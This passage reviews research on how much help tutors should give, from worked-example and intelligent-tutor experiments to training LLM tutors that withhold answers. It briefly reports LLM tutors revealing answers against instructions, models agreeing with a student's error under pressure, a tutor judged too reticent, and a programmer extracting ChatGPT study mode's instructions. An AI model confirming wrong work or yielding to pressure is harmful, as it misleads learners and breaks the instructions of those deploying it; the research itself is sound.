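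Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007, in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, that inquiry and problem-based learning, done properly, include a lot of guidance. A teacher simplifies the task, asks questions that direct students' attention, and gives a short explanation when they need one. On this view, inquiry learning often works because of this scaffolding, and Kirschner and his co-authors had attacked a version of it that few of its supporters would defend.

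Much of the disagreement stems from what worked examples were compared with. In many experiments, including Sweller and Cooper's, the comparison group solved problems with little or no help. These results are good evidence against leaving beginners to work alone, but much weaker evidence about students whose tutor breaks up the task and corrects each mistake. The advantage of worked examples seems smaller for those students, though it may not disappear. *The worked-example effect* (2009) reports that adding faded examples to a Cognitive Tutor, which already gave hints and feedback, still saved students time.

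The experiments also don't justify dropping problem solving. Sweller and Cooper's successful students solved every second equation themselves, and the expertise reversal effect implies they should have solved a larger share as they improved.

### Example first or problem first?

Research on worked examples suggests that beginners should see a solution before they try a problem, whereas in productive failure they try first. Researchers have compared the two orders in short experiments, giving each student either an example followed by a problem or a problem followed by an example. Putting the example first raised test scores by about 0.35 SD on average, but the results varied widely, and several experiments found no difference. Kapur's results from Singapore seem to contradict the benefit of putting the example first.

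The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given what each test measured. Trying first helped Kapur's students with concepts but not with calculation, whereas Sweller and Cooper's students gained only on problems that closely resembled their examples. A student can learn a procedure from an example without understanding why it works, and trying the problem first may help them understand it without making them better at carrying it out.

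The studies also differ in what happened after the attempt. In the short experiments, students who got stuck simply received an example, while Kapur's teacher made the failed attempts part of the lesson.

Students also need to be able to learn from the attempt itself. In the football problem, students could see when an idea failed, but a beginner who makes a wrong move in 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 may not realise it is wrong. Cognitive load theory would also predict that trying first works worst when a problem has many parts to keep in mind at once. That fits the randomised experiment with the more complex material, in which students who received instruction first did better even on transfer.

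This explanation is plausible but not established, because it relies on comparing studies that differ in many ways at once, including the students' ages and the length of the lessons. Their findings conflict only on the order of teaching. In both Kapur's classes and Sweller and Cooper's experiments, every student who did well had seen a complete solution before the test.

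## What happened when earlier computer tutors gave or withheld help?

Most students in the worked-example experiments had no tutor. In an intelligent tutoring system, software provides the help, so researchers can change one part of it, such as the timing of error messages, without changing the rest of the lesson. They have run such experiments since the 1980s. The designers of those systems faced much the same choice as the designers of LLM tutors about how much to tell a stuck student.

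### Checking answers or checking steps

Slides by VanLehn (2012) illustrate two common designs. With an answer-based tutor, the student solves the problem on paper and types in only the answer, which the program marks. With a step-based tutor, the student enters each line of working and gets a response to it. If a student adds 2x to the left side of 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 instead of subtracting it, a step-based tutor can flag the mistake as soon as the student writes 7x − 3 = 9. An answer-based tutor can only reject the final answer, 12/7, and the student has to find the wrong line.

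According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn's 2011 review of the experiments found that human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD over no tutoring, step-based tutors by 0.76 SD, and answer-based tutors by only 0.31 SD. An average student would rise to about the 78th percentile with a step-based tutor and to about the 62nd with an answer-based one. Tutors that also asked about the reasoning behind each step brought no further gain. These results did not support the common belief among researchers that more frequent interaction made tutoring more effective, with human tutors well ahead of any program. The figures are averages over many different studies, so we can't tell from them which feature of step-based tutoring makes the difference.

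The benefit also depends on the test. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) combined 50 evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 SD, but the gain depended heavily on whether the test was developed locally or standardised. In *Cognitive Tutors: Lessons Learned* (1995), Anderson, Corbett and colleagues report that classes using their algebra tutor in 1987–88 did no better than classes without it. The researchers mainly blamed the screen layout, which split each calculation into boxes. On the paper test, students had to rearrange equations line by line, and it wasn't obvious how the boxes related to that.

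### When to point out an error

Albert Corbett and John Anderson tested the timing of feedback with the Lisp Tutor, a program that taught students to program in Lisp. Students worked through the same exercises with one of four versions of the tutor, then took tests without it.

| Version | What the tutor did about errors | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | Explained each error at once and required a correction | 55% |
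| Error flagging | Put the error in bold type and explained it only if asked | 55% |
| Feedback on demand | Did nothing until the student asked for a check | 58% |
| No feedback | Told students only whether a solution was correct, if they asked | 43% |

The three groups with feedback scored about the same, and all scored reliably higher than the group without it. Students with immediate feedback finished the exercises fastest, and students without feedback took about three times as long.

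Anderson and colleagues don't think feedback raised the scores directly. The three versions with feedback kept students on each exercise until they solved it, whereas students without feedback left 25% of the exercises unsolved. With enough time, those students might have solved the rest and scored as well as the others.

An earlier experiment fits this explanation. In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) tested the same four kinds of feedback on 55 students during the first two lessons of the course, which were easy enough that most students could eventually finish without help. Students in the no-feedback group who gave up saw a correct solution. The groups did not differ significantly in test scores or time.

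Withholding feedback still had drawbacks that don't show in the average scores. The less help students had, the more closely their scores followed their general ability, which the researchers judged from later tests in the course. Students without feedback also found the exercises easiest, rating their difficulty at 2.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for students with immediate feedback, perhaps because nothing had drawn attention to their mistakes. Their ratings of how well they had learned the material had little relation to their test scores, while the ratings of students who saw their errors at once were more accurate. These findings are tentative because each group had only about 14 students, but they suggest that a tutor that doesn't point out errors can leave students overconfident.

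### How much to explain

It is less clear whether a tutor should also explain the error. Corbett and Anderson mention earlier experiments with the Lisp Tutor, including one published by Anderson and others in 1989, in which removing the content of the feedback did not affect test scores. In Jean McKendree's 1990 experiment with a geometry tutor, however, students did better when error messages reminded them of the goal they should be pursuing than when the messages only marked a step as wrong.

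Koedinger and Aleven reviewed these experiments in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007) and concluded that a tutor should withhold information "very sparingly" during tutored problem solving. Their advice applies to tutors that already withhold the solution by having students attempt every step. They found little reason in the experiments for such tutors to also withhold feedback that a step is wrong, or an explanation that the student needs.

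More recent evidence also favours telling students whether they are right. *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?* analysed 1,169 feedback messages from a chemistry tutor to 61 students about to start university. Messages about correctness were associated with faster learning, whatever the students' prior knowledge. Indirect feedback was associated with slower learning, as were messages that explained the next step before the student had made a mistake. The researchers suggest that the next-step messages were too vague. However, they did not assign students to different kinds of message, and struggling students may simply receive more of some kinds than of others.

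### Adding worked examples to a tutor

Adding worked examples is one way for a tutor to withhold less information. In 2006, Bruce McLaren and colleagues added them to a chemistry tutor and found no gain in learning. Rolf Schwonke and colleagues reported in 2007 that faded examples saved students time in a Cognitive Tutor. *How Much Assistance is Helpful to Students in Discovery Learning?* (Borek, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) cites three studies of chemistry problems in which students learned most efficiently when they alternated between examples and tutored problems.

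So worked examples seem to save time inside a tutor without adding much to what students learn. This may be partly because students with a tutor can already get something close to a worked example by asking for every available hint.

*Learning with an algebra computer tutor* (Sale and Muldner) reproduces a hint sequence from the Geometry Cognitive Tutor that shows why. The student has to find the radius of a circle.

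1. The first hint tells the student to enter the radius.
2. The next asks how to calculate the radius from the diameter.
3. The third states that the radius is half the diameter.
4. The bottom-out hint gives the value, 46.5.

A student who reads all four hints gets the problem, the rule and the result, which together make an annotated example of that step. If the student asks for every hint on every step, the whole problem becomes a worked example. A student who clicks straight through to 46.5 gets only the answer, but may still work out the rule by stopping to ask where the number came from.

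Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, looked for signs of such pauses in the records of 39 students who had used this tutor. The records showed when students clicked and typed, but not what they were thinking about. A student might also think about the hint either before typing the answer or afterwards, while the tutor was already timing the next step. The researchers therefore estimated each student's thinking time in two parts:

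thinking time = (time from hint to answer − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on a step)

They took a student's fastest answer as the typing time. They estimated the usual time from steps that came after one the student had solved without a bottom-out hint, and used medians so that a student who left the room for 25 minutes wouldn't distort the estimate.

Students who spent longer thinking about bottom-out hints, which give the answer, learned more. The correlation between thinking time and learning gain was 0.48 among 18 students who used the ordinary tutor and 0.41 among 19 who also had to name the theorem behind each answer. Naming the theorem let the researchers time the second part of the thinking more directly. Total time on the ordinary tutor was a weaker predictor, at 0.23. The correlation does not prove that the pauses caused the learning, because thoughtful students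 may both pause over hints and learn more for other reasons. But it is some evidence against assuming that every student who goes straight to the last hint is cheating.

### General hints or the exact step

Sale and Muldner tested whether giving the step away in a hint matters. They built two versions of an algebra tutor and recruited 50 undergraduates who had taken no university mathematics. Students rearranged equations made up of letters, such as y = (a + x)b, to isolate x. In one version, every hint gave the exact equation to enter next. In the other, hints described the next goal and then, if the student asked again, the operation to use and the variable to move, but never the resulting equation. Both versions marked each entry right or wrong, and students had to get every step right before going on to the next problem.

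After adjusting for pretest scores, Sale and Muldner found almost no difference between the groups. Out of 40 points, students given exact steps rose from 10.8 to 26.2 on average, and students given general hints rose from 15.7 to 28.1. Students who used more general hints tended to learn more, but there was little sign of this with exact steps. Students given exact steps also asked for their next hint sooner after an entry, after about 6 seconds rather than 18. The researchers suspect that some of these students had started copying.

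The study had only 47 usable participants and no delayed test, so it could have missed a modest difference or one that appears only later. The general hints also gave away a fair amount. A student told to move b to the other side by addition only has to write the step down. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a tutor that asks only open questions.

Sale and Muldner also describe a 2011 analysis of the physics tutor Andes, in which Muldner and others estimated that students had only about a 25% chance of learning a rule after seeing a hint about it. The figure was similar for general hints and bottom-out hints, perhaps because students often do too little with a hint for its wording to matter.

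### Whole solutions or step-by-step help

A tutor could also show the whole solution at once when a student gets a problem wrong. *To Tutor or Not to Tutor* (Razzaq and Heffernan, 2009) compared this with step-by-step help on ASSISTments, a free web platform that Massachusetts schools used to prepare students for state mathematics tests. In the step-by-step version, a student who gave a wrong answer had to answer a series of smaller questions, each with hints, before moving on.

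In an earlier study, the researchers had given both groups the same number of problems, so students with step-by-step help spent longer learning. This time, 88 eighth-graders spent 20 minutes with each version, on different topics. On writing algebraic expressions, students got through about 17 problems with solutions and 12 with step-by-step help.

Students who had scored above average on a practice test gained more from solutions, while the others gained slightly more from step-by-step help. This contrast could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.17), and the main analysis included only 54 students after the researchers excluded those with perfect pretest scores. The contrast was statistically significant on one difficult question, in which students had to write an expression for a runner's speed over 26 miles when the run took x minutes less than the runner's average of 208 minutes. But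 the researchers singled out this question after seeing the overall results.

The pattern seems to contradict the expertise reversal effect, which implies that weaker students should gain most from full solutions. Razzaq and Heffernan class step-by-step help as withholding information because students have to produce each step. But it also breaks the problem into parts, marks each one, and offers hints for it, which may support a weak student more than a full solution that is hard to follow. If so, the weaker students did better with more support and the stronger students with less, as the effect predicts.

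The stronger students weren't experts either. They had scored above 56% on the practice test, and they saw a solution only to problems they had just got wrong or asked for help with. They may have been missing just one idea, which they could find in the solution before moving on. Razzaq and Heffernan suggest that attention also matters, because having to answer questions may keep weaker students from skimming.

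*Do College Students Learn Math the Same Way as Middle School Students?* (Smalenberger and Smalenberger) describes another ASSISTments experiment, which found a larger advantage for step-by-step help. It involved 186 eighth-graders, over 80% of them from a school whose test scores were in the bottom 5% of the state. Students with step-by-step help gained 35% on average, and those with worked examples gained 13%.

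In their own study, however, Smalenberger and Smalenberger found that 330 college students did better after explanations than after hints. When students asked for help with a homework question, ASSISTments gave them a written explanation, a video explanation or written hints. They got the next question right 49% of the time after a written explanation, 39% after a video and 13.5% after hints.

Such a large gap is somewhat suspicious. The platform chose at random among the kinds of help available for a question, yet it delivered 3,161 written explanations and only 902 sets of hints. Many questions probably didn't offer all three kinds, so the hints may have belonged to harder material. The next question was also often another part of the same problem, and nobody tested the students later without help. The study is better evidence that explanations helped students keep going than that they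 helped them learn.

### Who decides when help arrives

The experiments so far mostly concern what a tutor tells students, but tutors also differ in whether they wait for a request or step in uninvited. In *Hints* (2010), Razzaq and Heffernan had 72 eighth-graders use two versions of ASSISTments, one that showed a hint after every error and one that showed hints only on request. The 61 students who finished both parts improved by 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and by 4.1 points with automatic hints. The difference was 0.35 SD, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.74.

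Whether hints came on request or automatically mattered most for students who often went all the way to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer. They gained 11 points with hints on request and nothing with automatic ones. This result isn't conclusive, because the students had used hints on request all year and the experiment lasted one class period. Automatic hints may have confused them. An automatic hint can also come too soon, when a student has made a slip they could have corrected alone.

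Borek and colleagues compared three levels of help in a simulated chemistry laboratory, where college students had to mix solutions to reach a target temperature. One group got no hints, but the program marked their final answer and gave the correct one if they were wrong. The second group could ask for hints and got a warning if they went far off track. The third group got an instruction before every action and had to follow it, even if they had found another correct route. The groups did equally well on questions like the ones they had practised, but the group that could ask for hints did best on conceptual questions.

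This result is weaker because technical faults forced the researchers to drop 63 of about 150 students, all from the two groups that got more help. That left 47 students in the group without hints, 16 in the middle group and 23 in the group with full instructions. The researchers say this did not affect the comparison, but the students who remained in the two smaller groups may have differed from those who were dropped.

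Step-by-step help can also put students off practising. In *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?*, Reddig, Gupta and colleagues report a 2026 experiment with 110 students at a technical college in Georgia, many with jobs and families, who chose to use an algebra tutor alongside their course. One version of the tutor made students fill in every step, which could mean 10 to 20 boxes for a factoring problem. Another showed a single box for the answer and a button that added steps one at a time. Students with the button averaged 79% in the course, against 65% for those who had to fill in every step. Students using a third version, which removed steps as they improved, averaged 76%, but the advantage over the first version was not statistically significant.

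In this experiment, students with the button could get the steps when they needed them and skip them otherwise. Students who had to fill in every step finished only about 35% of the problems they started. Reddig and colleagues estimate that the extra practice students got with the button accounts for about 28% of its grade advantage. VanLehn's averages favour step-based tutors, but those tutors can't help students who close the program.

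Tutors that wait for a request work less well for students who need help and don't ask. Alam, Maniktala and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowing When Help Is Needed Improve Subgoal Hint Performance*, used a model to predict when students working on logic proofs needed help, and showed them a goal to aim for next. These students avoided help less often than students who used a tutor without these features, and those who had started with little proficiency wrote shorter proofs on the final test. The researchers changed both the timing and the content of the hints, so either could explain the improvement. Still, stepping in when a student probably needs help seems more promising than reacting to every error.

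### Asking for too much help or too little

Tutors that give hints on request rely on students knowing when to ask, and many don't. Some students click through the hints to get the answer (help abuse), while others guess or struggle on when a hint would be useful (help avoidance). According to Razzaq and Heffernan, Aleven and colleagues observed students using a tutor in 2004 and classed 72% of the students' actions as unproductive help-seeking.

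That figure depends on what the researchers counted as unproductive. Shih and colleagues point out that the model behind it, like several others, treats skipping to the bottom-out hint as a fault, even though some students may be looking for a worked example to study. The true rate of harmful behaviour may therefore be lower.

Asking for little help isn't always a fault either. In Corbett and Anderson's 1990 experiment, only 3 of the 11 students who could ask the Lisp Tutor to check their code ever did. In the later experiment with longer and harder lessons, students with feedback on demand didn't ask for it until they had a complete draft in 90% of the exercises, and they learned as much as students who saw each error immediately. However, they couldn't move on until their code worked, so they would eventually find out if something was wrong.

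In *Stoic Behavior in Hint Seeking when Learning using an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Miwa, Terai and colleagues (2013) had 49 students in a cognitive science class use a tutor for logic proofs that began each problem with the least help and let them increase it. Students who kept the help low gained more, whether they had started with high or low scores. Because students chose the level themselves, those who kept it low may also have been more motivated. In the next year's class, the tutor began each problem with the most help and let 28 students reduce it. These students didn't use less help on easy problems than on hard ones, and the level they chose had no detectable relation to what they learned. Students seem to find it easier to refrain from asking for help than to give up help they already have.

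Ido Roll, Aleven and others built the Help Tutor, a program that tracked how students used hints and taught them to seek help better. According to Miwa and colleagues, students in an early trial could say more about how to seek help but did not learn more of the subject. In a later trial, published in 2011, students did seek help better and continued to do so on new material over the following month.

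## What do these findings predict for a tutor that never gives the answer?

Unlike older systems, a tutor that never gives the answer can't offer a bottom-out hint to a student who stays stuck or a worked example to a student who hasn't learned the method. How much a student loses without this help depends largely on how likely that student is to find the next step alone. Koedinger and Philip Pavlik, a psychologist who models memory, expressed this idea as a formula.

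### The assistance formula

Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, give it as follows:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

Their project description does not define the letters, but Pavlik's later work uses matching quantities, which suggest this reading:

- L is the learning a student can expect per unit of cost.
- P is the probability that the student gets the step right.
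- Sb and Sc are the benefit and cost of a success.
- Fb and Fc are the benefit and cost of a failure.

The main drawback of never giving the answer is the time it takes. LearnLab's *Optimized scheduling* defines efficiency as lasting learning gained per unit of instructional time. Eglington and Pavlik (2020), in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, also count gains and time spent separately for correct and incorrect attempts, though they combine them slightly differently.

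More help makes a student more likely to succeed, so P rises. But a student probably learns less from a success when the tutor did most of the thinking, so Sb falls. Learning can therefore rise with more help up to a point and then fall, a curve that Pavlik and Koedinger describe as an upside-down U.

Suppose two students, Tom and Ines, are stuck on 5x − 3 = 2x + 9. If the tutor asks a question, Tom has an 80% chance of finding the next step and Ines has a 10% chance. All the numbers here are invented. A student who finds the step gains 10 points of learning in 2 minutes, while one who fails gains 2 points in 4 minutes. If the tutor instead states the step and the reason for it, either student is certain to carry it out and gains 4 points in 2 minutes.

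| | Tom (P = 0.8) | Ines (P = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor asks a question | 8.4 points in 2.4 minutes, so L = 3.5 | 2.8 points in 3.8 minutes, so L = 0.7 |
| Tutor states the step | 4 points in 2 minutes, so L = 2 | 4 points in 2 minutes, so L = 2 |

For Ines, the first calculation is (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4). Per minute, Tom learns more from the question and Ines learns more from being told. With these numbers, a student with a 50% chance of finding the step would learn the same amount per minute either way.

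Real parameter values are hard to get. In the slides *Learning Science and Technology to Understand Your Domain and Improve Student Learning*, Koedinger notes that researchers need data to set them. He also counts 15 ways instruction can vary. With three settings for each and two stages of learning, that makes more than 205 trillion combinations.

The best-developed application is vocabulary practice, where accounting for time makes a large difference. Eglington and Pavlik simulated students learning Japanese words for 22 minutes and taking a test three days later. In the best schedule, students practised words they had just under a 94% chance of recalling, because failures took so much time. An earlier simulation by other researchers, which ignored this time, had favoured words with a 40% chance. A failed attempt at an equation may teach more than a forgotten word does, so the 94% figure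 is weak evidence about algebra.

The formula and the earlier experiments together support six predictions that trials could prove wrong, but the formula can't predict the size of any effect for an LLM tutor.

### 1. Free access to answers raises practice scores and lowers test scores

Students who can get answers before trying a problem will do better during practice than students without a tutor, but worse on a later unassisted test. A tutor that withholds answers will prevent most of that drop in test performance.

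The main reason is that when students copy an answer, they skip the attempt. In the lesson on diagnosing heart attacks, students who could look at the answers first learned less than those who had to respond first. Schmucker (2025) trained algorithms to choose among kinds of help, such as hints and keyword definitions, and found that the help that did most for a student's next try at the same question was not always the best for later questions.

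To test this prediction, researchers need a group that practises without any tutor. Otherwise they can't tell whether free access to answers harmed learning or withholding them improved it. The prediction fails if students with free access do as well on the unassisted test as students who practised alone, or if withholding answers leaves most of the gap between those two groups in place.

### 2. Withholding alone adds little to ordinary practice

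A tutor that only withholds the answer leaves a student in much the same position as working through a textbook exercise without the answer. Students may well learn more from such a tutor than from a chatbot that gives answers, but no more than from the textbook. Any further gain should come from accurate feedback and from explanations after a failed attempt.

According to the formula, the students who need those explanations most are the ones who fail most often. Suppose the tutor explains the step whenever a student fails a question, so that the student gains 6 points from the failed question instead of 2 but spends 5 minutes on it instead of 4. Ines's learning rises from 0.7 to 1.4 points per minute, while Tom's hardly changes because he seldom fails.

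The Lisp Tutor results fit this prediction only loosely, since feedback there seems to have helped mainly by keeping students at each exercise until they solved it. The study by Chi and colleagues gives a better reason to doubt the prediction, because students whose tutors held back explanations did about as well as students who heard full ones. Those students had a text to consult, however.

We would have strong evidence against the prediction if a tutor asked questions, never explained or said whether the student was right, and still clearly beat ordinary practice on an unassisted test. The prediction would also be doubtful if adding accurate feedback and explanations to such a tutor made no difference.

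### 3. Beginners do at least as well with worked examples they have to explain

A student who doesn't know the method should learn at least as much from a solved problem with prompts to explain its steps as from a series of hints, often in less time. The solved problem's advantage should shrink as the student learns, and may reverse.

The evidence is strongest that worked examples save time. LearnLab's *PSLC Integrated Project Summary* reports that students using the Geometry Cognitive Tutor needed 20% less time when it included worked examples, and learned as much or more. They learned more still when the tutor decided for each student when to move from examples to problems. Students studying examples talked more about geometric principles and how the text matched the diagram, while those solving problems talked more about which calculation to do next.

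The evidence on the reversal is less consistent. In *Assistance Dilemma English Articles*, Wylie, Mitamura and colleagues taught 63 learners of English when to use "a" and "the". Those with low pretest scores learned more for the time they spent if they also had to explain their choices, while those with high scores did better with practice alone. In a second study, 101 students either chose the article themselves or explained the one in a completed sentence, and the two groups learned equally well.

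McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, compared four kinds of examples and problems. Worked examples took the least time and mental effort. The researchers found no sign that prior knowledge changed which kind worked best. They suspected that plentiful feedback had masked differences in learning, so McLaren, van Gog and Ganoe repeated the comparison with less feedback. Worked examples again saved time without changing what students learned.

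The prediction would be wrong if beginners with a hint-only tutor did better on a delayed test than beginners who spent the same time explaining worked examples. If examples had the same advantage over hints among students who already knew the method, only the claim that this advantage shrinks as students learn would be wrong.

### 4. The longer a student is stuck, the more a stated step helps

Each question the student can't answer gives the tutor evidence about the student. Suppose a tutor thinks the odds are three to one that a student is like Tom rather than Ines. The chance that a question will work is then about 63%. If the student can't answer, the student is now more likely to be like Ines, and the chance that another question will work falls to 38%. After a second failure, it falls to 19%. With the values in the table, the tutor should ask one question and then state the step if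 the student can't answer it.

This calculation assumes that a student who can't answer one question learns nothing from it that helps with the next. A good question might reveal part of the method, which would justify asking another. Wood and Wood's human tutor gave about three increasingly explicit cues before supplying the answer, so the right number of questions may well be more than one.

Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, cite evidence that students who flounder too much may also not remember how they eventually solved a problem. They describe two experiments by Brunstein and colleagues in which college students learned to solve algebra-like problems in an unfamiliar graphical form. Students without instruction made the most errors at first but did best on later problems. When another group had only a quarter as many practice problems, about half of the uninstructed students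 felt lost and wanted to quit, and the rest did worse than students who had received instruction.

A rule against giving the answer doesn't tell a tutor what to do when a student is stuck, as *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) points out. The paper argues that the kind and amount of help should depend on how long the student has been stuck.

To test the prediction fairly, researchers would have to wait until students had failed to answer two questions, then randomly give each student either a third question or the next step. Comparing long struggles with short ones would mislead, because weaker students and students with harder problems tend to struggle longer. If the students who got a third question did as well on later unassisted problems as those who got the next step, without taking much longer, the prediction would be wrong.

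### 5. Many students will try to get the answer or ignore the hints

The formula measures learning, but a student with homework due may care only about finishing. For that student, answering a tutor's question is extra work, and the quickest way to finish is to get the tutor to give in. Students clicked through hints in older tutors for much the same reason. With an LLM tutor, they can also argue. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, warns that a model guided only by a prompt does not reliably withhold the answer when a frustrated student pressures it.

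Making help harder to get is not an adequate solution. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) draws on Aleven's research to argue that students may overuse answers when help is too easy to get and stop seeking help when it takes too much effort. Too little help can also be demoralising. In the simulated chemistry laboratory that Borek and colleagues studied, one student wrote, "It makes me feel really stupid." In *The Assistance Dilemma and Discovery Learning*, McLaren takes this as a sign that students without hints may have become frustrated and worked less hard. A student complained of "communist chemistry" after having to follow instructions at every step.

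Students should behave differently when the task gives them a reason to think, such as an unassisted test that counts towards their grade or a requirement to explain their solution in class. The prediction would be wrong if students doing ordinary graded homework rarely asked for the answer and acted on most hints. It would be partly wrong if they often tried to get the answer but an upcoming test made no difference.

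### 6. Wrongly confirming a student's work undoes the benefit

A student who can see a full solution can compare it with their own work. If the tutor withholds the solution, its verdict may be the student's only way of finding an error. Suppose a student solving 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 correctly reaches 5x = 2x + 12, then writes 7x = 12. If the tutor accepts that line, the student has practised a mistake and has more reason to trust it.

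In the formula, this could make the benefit of a failure negative. If every failure ends in a false confirmation that sets the student back 4 points, and the times stay the same, Tom's learning per minute falls from 3.5 to 3. Ines's falls to about −0.7, so she ends up with less than she started with. False confirmations should therefore do the most harm to the students who make the most errors.

This is the most speculative of the six predictions. The older tutors marked work against a programmed model, so experiments with them mostly compared accurate feedback with less feedback or none. Researchers could test the prediction by checking whether students repeat the errors a tutor wrongly confirmed when they work without the tutor. The prediction would fail if these students did no worse on those steps than students who had received accurate feedback.

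### How far findings from older tutors apply

Developers of older tutors wrote the help in advance. If a student using a Cognitive Tutor turns 3(2x − 5) = 9 into 6x − 5 = 9, the program matches the step to a known mistake and points out that the 3 must also multiply the 5. An LLM writes a new reply each time, so two students with the same tutor may get very different help. It can respond to a half-formed idea that no programmer foresaw, which might make its questions more useful than a fixed hint. But VanLehn's review found no further gain when older tutors also discussed the reasoning behind each step, so conversation alone is not a reason to expect better results.

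An LLM also judges student work less reliably than a tutor that checks it against programmed rules. It may solve an equation correctly and still misread the student's working, or agree with an error because the student insists. Findings about accurate feedback may therefore not apply to a tutor whose feedback is sometimes wrong.

Another difference is that developers built the older programs to withhold a step until a student asked for it, whereas an LLM's training favours direct answers. According to *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), even the text an LLM first learns from mostly puts an answer straight after a question. A trial of an LLM tutor may therefore test a weaker form of withholding than its developers intended.

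Most of the older experiments also used problems with definite steps and answers. In writing or design, the help can become part of the work a teacher grades. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) discusses this difficulty for students inventing mathematical problems, since an LLM can either guide a revision or write the revised problem. A teacher may then learn little about the student from a better result, and it is less clear what counts as withholding the answer.

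Finally, students in a classroom experiment usually had one tutor and no easy way around it. A student at home can paste the same equation into another chatbot. Withholding answers may therefore work in a supervised lesson but fail for homework, even with the same tutor.

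## How are LLM tutors trained and tested to withhold answers?

The simplest way to make an LLM withhold answers is to instruct it to. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, it ran on the ordinary model with extra instructions, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer step by step*. The mode first asked questions to find out what the student wanted and already understood, then gave out information a little at a time. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes it as help with working through problems step by step "instead of just getting an answer".

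Anthropic introduced a similar learning mode for its chatbot Claude in April 2025, and Google's Gemini has one called Guided Learning. Khanmigo, a tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, also relies on carefully written prompts, according to *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025).

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, got ChatGPT to print what appear to be study mode's instructions. He also quotes OpenAI's list of the behaviours these instructions encourage: active participation, managing cognitive load, reflecting on one's own learning, curiosity, and useful feedback. The list doesn't rule out showing a solution, and worked examples are one of the best-tested ways to reduce a beginner's cognitive load.

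OpenAI used instructions for study mode because it could change them quickly in response to feedback, and accepted that the tutor would sometimes behave inconsistently or make mistakes. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* adds that students could turn the mode off at any time, so they could get an answer without having to persuade the tutor to give it.

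Instructions from schools can be much blunter. *LearnLM* (Google's LearnLM team, 2024) gives an example for a beginners' programming course. It tells the tutor to guide students without giving away the answer or the code, and threatens to "fire" it if it writes long replies and again if it helps students cheat.

LLM tutors sometimes reveal answers even when instructed not to. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), several models tutored a simulated student in mathematics with instructions never to reveal the answer. Another LLM judged that GPT-4o gave away the solution in 35% of conversations, DeepSeek V3 in 47% and Qwen2.5-72B in 61%. These models are now well out of date, but results like these led researchers to look for more reliable methods than prompting.

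### Training a model to follow a teacher's instructions

Google's team asked schools and education companies what they wanted from an AI tutor, and concluded that no single definition of good teaching would suit every age group, subject and product. The team therefore trained LearnLM, a version of Gemini, to follow whatever teaching instructions a developer or school gives it, which the team calls "pedagogical instruction following".

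In the first of the training's two main parts, the model learned from example conversations. Each began with a different instruction describing how the tutor taught. The instructions had to be specific because the model learns to ignore a vague one, which doesn't help it predict what the tutor will say next.

In the second part, people rated the model's replies by how well they followed the instructions. The team trained a separate reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust LearnLM to produce more of the kinds of replies that the reward model scored highly. This improved how well LearnLM followed instructions considerably more than the example conversations did.

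The team mixed this material into Gemini's general training, so that the same model could withhold an answer when instructed to and give one otherwise. They also trained LearnLM to put a developer's instructions ahead of a student's. The developer therefore decides how much the tutor withholds, and could also instruct it to start with a worked example.

To test LearnLM, the team had experienced tutors play students in 49 scenarios, talking to LearnLM and another model, in either order. Other experts read the conversations and preferred LearnLM, with an average preference strength of 31% over GPT-4o and 13% over the version of Gemini it was based on. The tutors playing students also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and that version of Gemini. One called LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them.

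### Training on predicted student answers

Raters can say whether a hint looks helpful, but not whether a student would be able to use it. Scarlatos and colleagues tried to include this by predicting the student's next response. For each point in a conversation, they collected several possible tutor replies, some from people and some from LLMs, and gave each a score:

s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here y is the predicted probability that the student will answer the tutor's next question correctly, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the reply's teaching quality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight λ, normally 0.5, sets how much each part counts. If two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the researchers used them as a training pair for direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a small model to make the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely.

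In one of their examples, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student has to find the profit on 50 dozen but has treated the $60 Chloe receives per dozen as her profit. The table shows three replies, where s is the rating divided by 10.

| Source of the reply | What the tutor did | y | Rating out of 10 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | Reminded the student that the strawberries cost money, and said to try again | 0.33 | 4 | 0.37 |
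| GPT-4o | Worked out the $5 profit on half a dozen, and asked for the total | 0.59 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Trained model | Asked for the cost of half a dozen: "how much is $50 divided by 2?" | 0.84 | 10 | 0.92 |

Across the test conversations, the trained model's replies had an average predicted success rate of 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's. The two models' ratings for teaching quality were almost identical.

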